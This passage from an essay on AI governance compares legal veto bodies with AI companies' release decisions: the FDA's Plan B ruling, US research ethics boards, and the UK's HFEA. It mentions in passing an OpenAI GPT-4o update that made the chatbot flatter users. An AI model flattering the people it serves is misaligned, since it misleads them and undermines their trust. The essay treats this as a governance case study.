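Opponents of the change maintained that the evidence really was incomplete. Sage, writing for the anti-abortion group Americans United for Life, defended the earlier age limit partly by arguing that nobody had shown that 17-year-olds could use the pill safely without a doctor. Others combined the two kinds of argument. The Susan B. Anthony List, another anti-abortion group, described the pill both as a potentially dangerous drug and as "abortion-inducing" (Washington Times, 2013).

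The studies did include only a few very young girls, and deciding how much evidence to require about them is partly a value judgement, as the argument from inductive risk implies. Korman's best point was that the FDA had applied a stricter standard to this drug than to more dangerous ones. Outsiders could check an AI company for the same inconsistency. If the company says that tests for bias are too uncertain to delay a release, they can ask whether it accepts equally uncertain tests for biological weapons.

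Vermont's senators avoided the word "safety" and Plan B's opponents relied on it because both groups chose terms on which the deciding body had legal power to act. This supports a modified version of the labelling claim. An official description can give an objection real power, as it did for ten years with Plan B, but the law determines which descriptions have this effect, and an independent judge may reject the description after comparing it with the evidence.

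### Ethics boards that can refuse a study

Some bodies, such as the boards that review research on people, can stop work on openly ethical grounds. In 1972 Americans learned that government doctors had left hundreds of Black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, without treatment for syphilis for decades to study the disease. Two years later Congress required research institutions to set up review boards. The Common Rule, a set of federal regulations, now governs these boards for most research on people that US agencies conduct or pay for.

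A board must have at least five members, including one who is not a scientist and one from outside the institution. It can approve a study, require changes, refuse it, or suspend it after it has begun. A university's leaders may cancel a study the board has approved but may not authorise one it has rejected.

The same regulations limit which risks a board may consider. It must weigh the risks to participants against the benefits to them and the importance of the knowledge the study is likely to produce. It should not count among the risks the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy.

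Suppose researchers want to find out which arguments change votes by having 200 volunteers talk politics with a chatbot. The board can require the researchers to get informed consent and to correct any false claims afterwards, and it can refuse the study if the conversations would be too distressing. It may count better knowledge of persuasion as a benefit, but it should not refuse the study because a political campaign might later use the results to manipulate millions of people.

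The restriction is sensible because, without it, board members could veto research on drugs policy or immigration if they disliked the conclusions it might support. The restriction also gives them a question they can answer from a description of the study. But it requires the board to ignore the wider social harms that matter most when a company releases an AI model.

Some researchers at Stanford University have tried to fill this gap with an Ethics and Society Review for applicants to an AI research fund (Bernstein et al., 2021). Applicants had to identify the harms their work might do to society and explain how they would reduce them, and the fund released no money until they had completed the process. A panel reviewed 41 proposals in the first year, and 58% of the researchers who answered a survey said the review had influenced the design of their project. No law required anyone to consult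 the panel, so its leverage came from the funding.

The Common Rule also leaves out most product tests by private companies. In January 2012 Facebook altered the mix of positive and negative posts shown to 689,003 users to see whether the mood of their own posts would change. Cornell University, where two of the researchers worked, decided that its board did not need to review the study because Facebook had run the experiment and the Cornell researchers had seen only the results. OpenAI likewise did not need a board's permission to test the flattering GPT-4o update.

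### Licensing embryo research in Britain

The UK's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) decides questions on which people disagree even more deeply. Parliament created it in 1990, after a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock reported on fertility treatment and embryo research. Nobody in the UK may create, keep or use a human embryo outside the body without a licence. The HFEA's chair, deputy chair and at least half its members must be neither doctors nor scientists who work in the field.

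Parliament kept the most contested decisions for itself. The Act forbids keeping an embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days or after the appearance of the *primitive streak*, a line of cells that marks the start of the body's layout, whichever comes first. At about that stage an embryo loses the ability to split into twins, which some people take to mean that an individual exists. The HFEA cannot license an exception, and breaking the limit can bring ten years in prison.

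Warnock wanted a limit on embryo research that everyone could understand and inspectors could enforce, and a number of days met both requirements. Biology did not determine the choice of 14. People who think an embryo has full moral status from fertilisation want no research at all, and others would accept a later limit. Legislators set a measurable threshold without settling this moral disagreement. The figures in AI companies' frameworks also combine measurement with judgement, but the companies choose those figures themselves.

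The 14-day limit barely restricted scientists for 25 years, because nobody could keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for that long. In 2016 two laboratories kept embryos alive for 12 to 13 days, then stopped the experiments. In 2024 the HFEA recommended extending the limit to 28 days, which only Parliament can do. People agree on a gate more easily before anyone wants to do what it would block, but most proposed gates on bias or emotional dependence concern products that companies already sell.

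Mitochondrial donation shows how the HFEA works when a technique is new. Mitochondria supply energy to cells and carry a little DNA of their own, which children inherit from their mothers. Faults in this DNA can cause fatal diseases. Doctors can move the parents' genetic material into a donor's egg that has healthy mitochondria. The child then has DNA from three people, and a daughter can pass the donor's DNA on to her own children. Opponents objected to inherited genetic change as well as to the medical risks.

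Different people answered different parts of the question, in a way close to the division between scientists and politicians that Alvin Weinberg proposed. An expert panel reviewed the safety evidence four times between 2011 and 2016, and the HFEA held a public consultation. In February 2015 the House of Commons voted by 382 to 128 to allow the technique. The HFEA licensed a clinic in Newcastle in 2017 and has decided each patient's case separately, asking whether her children would face a significant risk of serious disease. By July 2025 eight babies had been born.

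A clinic that the HFEA refuses can ask an appeals committee to reconsider and can then go to the High Court on a point of law. Patients have also challenged its decisions in court. In 1996 the HFEA refused to let Diane Blood use her dead husband's sperm, or take it abroad, because he had never consented in writing. The Court of Appeal found that the HFEA had given too little weight to her right under European law to seek treatment in another country. The HFEA reconsidered and let her take the sperm to Belgium.

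### What gives a veto its force

| Who gives the view | Question | Can the work go ahead without their approval? | Who can review or overrule them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thiokol's engineers in 1986 | Is it safe to launch in this cold? | Yes | Their managers |
| US research ethics board | Are the risks to participants reasonable, and have they consented? | No, if the Common Rule applies | The board itself, after hearing the researcher |
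| HFEA | Does the work meet the conditions in the Act? | No | An appeals committee, then the High Court |
| FDA, for over-the-counter sale | Can people use the drug safely without a doctor? | No | The health secretary and the federal courts |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Has the model crossed a threshold, and are its safeguards sufficient? | Yes, if leadership decides so | OpenAI's leadership, whose decision the board can reverse |

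The research boards, the HFEA and the FDA all get their power from law, so the people they refuse cannot ignore them as Axon ignored its ethics board. Applicants also need approval before starting, so the work waits if the evidence is thin or the members cannot agree. Boisjoly, by contrast, had to prove his case to stop the launch.

These bodies also answer a narrower question than "Is this ethical?" A research board considers how a study affects its participants, and the HFEA considers whether a project meets conditions that Parliament wrote. A defined question lets applicants prepare for a decision and lets others see when a body has exceeded its powers. This narrowness makes a research board workable, but it also limits the veto, because the board cannot consider how research affects society.

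A right of appeal makes a strong veto easier to accept, because a mistaken refusal need not be final. Research boards offer the weakest right of appeal. They must give reasons and let the researcher respond, but ordinarily no outside body can reverse a refusal. They have still lasted for half a century, so a veto's survival may depend less on outside appeal than on legal power and required approval.

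None of these features depends on whether people call the subject ethical or technical. This counts against the view that contested values are unsuitable for a gate. However, Parliament took six years after Warnock's report to reach the settlement that created the HFEA, and research boards followed a scandal that almost everyone condemned. A similar legislative settlement on political bias in chatbots is much less certain.

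### Delay and inconsistency

Researchers have complained about ethics boards for decades, with some good evidence. Green and colleagues (2006) sent one low-risk study of medical care to the boards of 43 US veterans' hospitals and clinics. One board exempted it from review, 10 gave it a quick review, 31 required a full review, and one rejected it as too dangerous. The process took 19 months and about 4,680 hours of staff time, or nearly 110 hours per site. Since 2020 the Common Rule has required most studies that span several US sites to use a single board. This prevents boards from contradicting each other over the same study, but different boards can still judge similar studies differently.

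The HFEA has been inconsistent too. In 2001 it agreed to let a couple choose an embryo whose tissue would match a sick older child, because doctors would also be testing the embryo for the same inherited disease. In 2002 it refused another couple on the grounds that their son's illness did not appear to be inherited, so the test would not benefit the embryo. The couple went to Chicago for treatment and had a matching baby in 2003. The HFEA changed its policy a year later.

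Delays also harm people who never appear in a board's records, such as patients who die before a treatment becomes available. A board is much more likely to face an inquiry for approving something dangerous than for refusing something useful, so its members may become too cautious. AI companies have the opposite incentive, because they earn money from a launch and may never see most of the harm.

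### Where the comparison with AI fails

An HFEA licence covers a named activity at a named clinic, and the FDA approves a drug for stated uses. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, more than its developer can list beforehand. A board could still ask narrow questions, such as whether the model ranks equally qualified job applicants differently depending on their names, but passing that test would reveal little about how the model affects a lonely teenager. Requiring approval for particular uses would be closer to how medicine is regulated than giving one ethical verdict on the whole system.

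AI also changes faster. In 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra less than three months apart, and it can alter a chatbot's personality between major versions. By the end of a 19-month review, hardly anyone would still be using the model under review. Reviewers would need standing tests and short deadlines, and would hold full hearings only for large changes. They would also have to decide which changes count as large, which is difficult because even the developer can misjudge a change, as OpenAI did when it expected the GPT-4o update to be subtle.

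Medical ethics relies heavily on consent. Researchers can ask a volunteer to accept a risk, and a patient can choose an experimental treatment. But a job applicant usually does not choose the software that ranks applications, and voters cannot opt out of living among people whom a chatbot has persuaded. A board for AI releases would have to weigh harms to people who had not consented to the risk, and the Common Rule offers little guidance on this.

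Finally, national vetoes have always had gaps. While the HFEA was still considering mitochondrial donation, a New York doctor used a related technique and transferred the embryo in Mexico, beyond the reach of US restrictions. But patients have to travel individually, and inspectors can find the premises, staff and equipment a clinic needs. Anyone can copy a model's published weights across a border in minutes, so a veto over an open-weight release has to come before publication.
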